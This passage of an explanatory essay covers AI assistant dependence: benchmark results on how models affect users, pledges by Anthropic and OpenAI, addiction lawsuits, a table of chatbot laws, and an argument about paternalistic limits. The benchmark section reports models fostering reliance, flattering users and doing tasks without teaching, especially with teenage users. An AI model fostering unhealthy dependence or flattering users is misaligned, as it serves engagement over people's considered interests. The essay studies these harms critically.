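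*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models in 48,540 simulated conversations, using 809 criteria, some of them from *HumanAgencyBench*. The models showed the desired behaviour in 69% of the relevant tests and avoided harmful behaviour in 53%. They did worst on learning and skills, where the figures were 46% and 16%. They were also 27 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps to try alone when the simulated user was a teenager rather than an adult.

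In a sample of conversations, most human experts agreed with the AI judge 83% of the time. But these tests measure how models reply to simulated users, not what happens to real people. *HumanAgencyBench* also warns developers against treating its scores as a target, partly because some users reasonably prefer assistants that score lower. For example, an experienced user may want an answer right away, based on sensible assumptions, instead of several clarifying questions.

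Companies can also look for dependence in real conversations. Sharma and colleagues used a reliance scale that runs from people who function normally without AI to people who can't get through the day without it. Unlike a score for a single reply, this scale could help a company identify which users to ask about their reliance.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, comes close to making considered interests the standard. It accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". A user may want working code without wanting to learn programming, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person's other sources of support.

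This is difficult because Claude has to guess what someone would endorse, often from one conversation. Ruth has never thought about whether she wants to write her own birthday notes, so she may have no preference for Claude to guess. The conversations Sharma studied predate this document, so they can't show whether it has helped.

OpenAI similarly promised in 2025 that ChatGPT would help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, without giving them an answer. It has also committed to optimising replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But it pays attention to how often people return, which it takes as a sign of usefulness. As Ruth's renewals show, people also return to a service because they can no longer manage without it.

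According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI tests for emotional reliance by checking whether ChatGPT's replies might encourage an unhealthy attachment, and OpenAI says an October 2025 update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The figures come from the company's own evaluations and reviews by clinicians. OpenAI can change the test or its promises at any time.

### Courts and laws

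Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for addictive design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in K.G.M. v. Meta found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. She says she became addicted as a child (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, disputing that it had set out to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

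Families have also sued OpenAI. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged in Raine v. OpenAI, filed in August 2025, that ChatGPT's safeguards were inadequate. Later suits concern delusions as well as suicide. Contented users are unlikely to sue, because they don't think anything has gone wrong.

Several governments have also passed or proposed rules:

| Rule | Protection for all users | Extra protection for minors |
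|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026 | Notice that the chatbot is an AI if users might think it human; a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts | Reminders to take a break at least every three hours; measures against sexual content |
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Reminders at least every three hours that the companion is not human; a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts | None in this law |
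| EU AI Act, bans in force since February 2025 | Ban on manipulative techniques that distort decisions and cause significant harm | Ban on harmful exploitation of vulnerability due to age, which also covers disability and poverty |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI, December 2025 | Reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use; an easy way to leave | A guardian's consent for emotional companionship |

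For adults, these rules mainly require companies to inform users and to help them in a crisis, or ban manipulation. None of them limits how many decisions an adult may hand over. New York's law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for productivity, so it may not cover Ruth's assistant. Even if it did, the required reminder that she is not talking to a human would repeat what she already knows.

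Stronger rules are easier to justify for minors. Parents already make many decisions for their children, and a child who has always had an assistant has no earlier preferences to compare with current ones. OpenAI offers parental controls and can notify parents. But companies can't apply such rules reliably unless they know which users are children, and checking ages may reduce adults' privacy.

### Who decides which enjoyment is a mistake

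Any compulsory safeguard for adults requires someone, such as a regulator, researcher or company employee, to decide which pleasures people are wrong to want. That person doesn't know how much Ruth values her evenings. Sugden's defence of passing wants also applies to chatbots. Regulators are also more likely to hear from people a service has harmed than from those who quietly enjoy it.

Experts also disagree about which assistant behavior is harmful. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ask where appropriate affirmation ends and harmful flattery begins, and accept that one group may reject another's criteria. They consider it harmful for an assistant to complete a student's task without teaching the student anything. Under Anthropic's standard, that could be acceptable, because the student might want it on reflection.

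Restrictions have a real cost for people who are satisfied. Suppose ten adults each spend 90 minutes a day with a companion chatbot. Seven of them planned to, and a legal limit of an hour would cost each of them 3 units of well-being. The other three planned to spend much less, and would each gain 4. The limit does more harm than good:

3 × 4 − 7 × 3 = −9

If the limit were optional and two of those three chose it, the gain would be 8 and nobody would lose anything.

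A legal limit can still produce a larger total gain than an optional one. If each of the three would gain 12 but only one asked for a limit, the legal limit would produce a gain of 36 − 21 = 15, compared with 12 from the optional one. This is the strongest argument for overriding people's choices, and it has some support, since phone users underestimated their own temptation. But it is hardest to show that people are mistaken when they are content and don't ask for limits. Their choice should stand unless their reliance meets the criterion for departing from their considered interests.

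The objection is weak when people set their own limits, choose to review their usage or ask to talk about cutting down. It also does not apply when users say what they want from a service. *Compass* (2026) let people steer their social media feeds with written preferences, which they mostly added to or changed while watching. Their feeds matched their wishes better overall but showed no clear improvement for content they wanted to avoid, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to help people resist temptation.

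Any training method is open to the charge of paternalism to some degree, because a company has to choose what to reward. Even rewarding a thumbs-up means deciding which of Ruth's wants count. Using later ratings is no more paternalistic, provided the assistant still does what she clearly asks. Refusing to write a birthday note because she needs the practice would be paternalistic.

A law could make commitment devices available without forcing anyone to use them. It could require companies to offer limits on particular tasks in every assistant, with changes taking effect only the next day. This would give people a stronger tool than the reminders they have now, but it wouldn't help people who don't realise they need one.

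None of these safeguards acts directly on competition between institutions. If Ruth limits her use of AI at work and her colleagues don't, she may write fewer reports than they do and lose her job. A council can give every user excellent controls and still let its last caseworkers retire without replacing them. Preventing that would take rules for the institutions themselves, such as a duty to keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI, and the public would have to pay for those staff.
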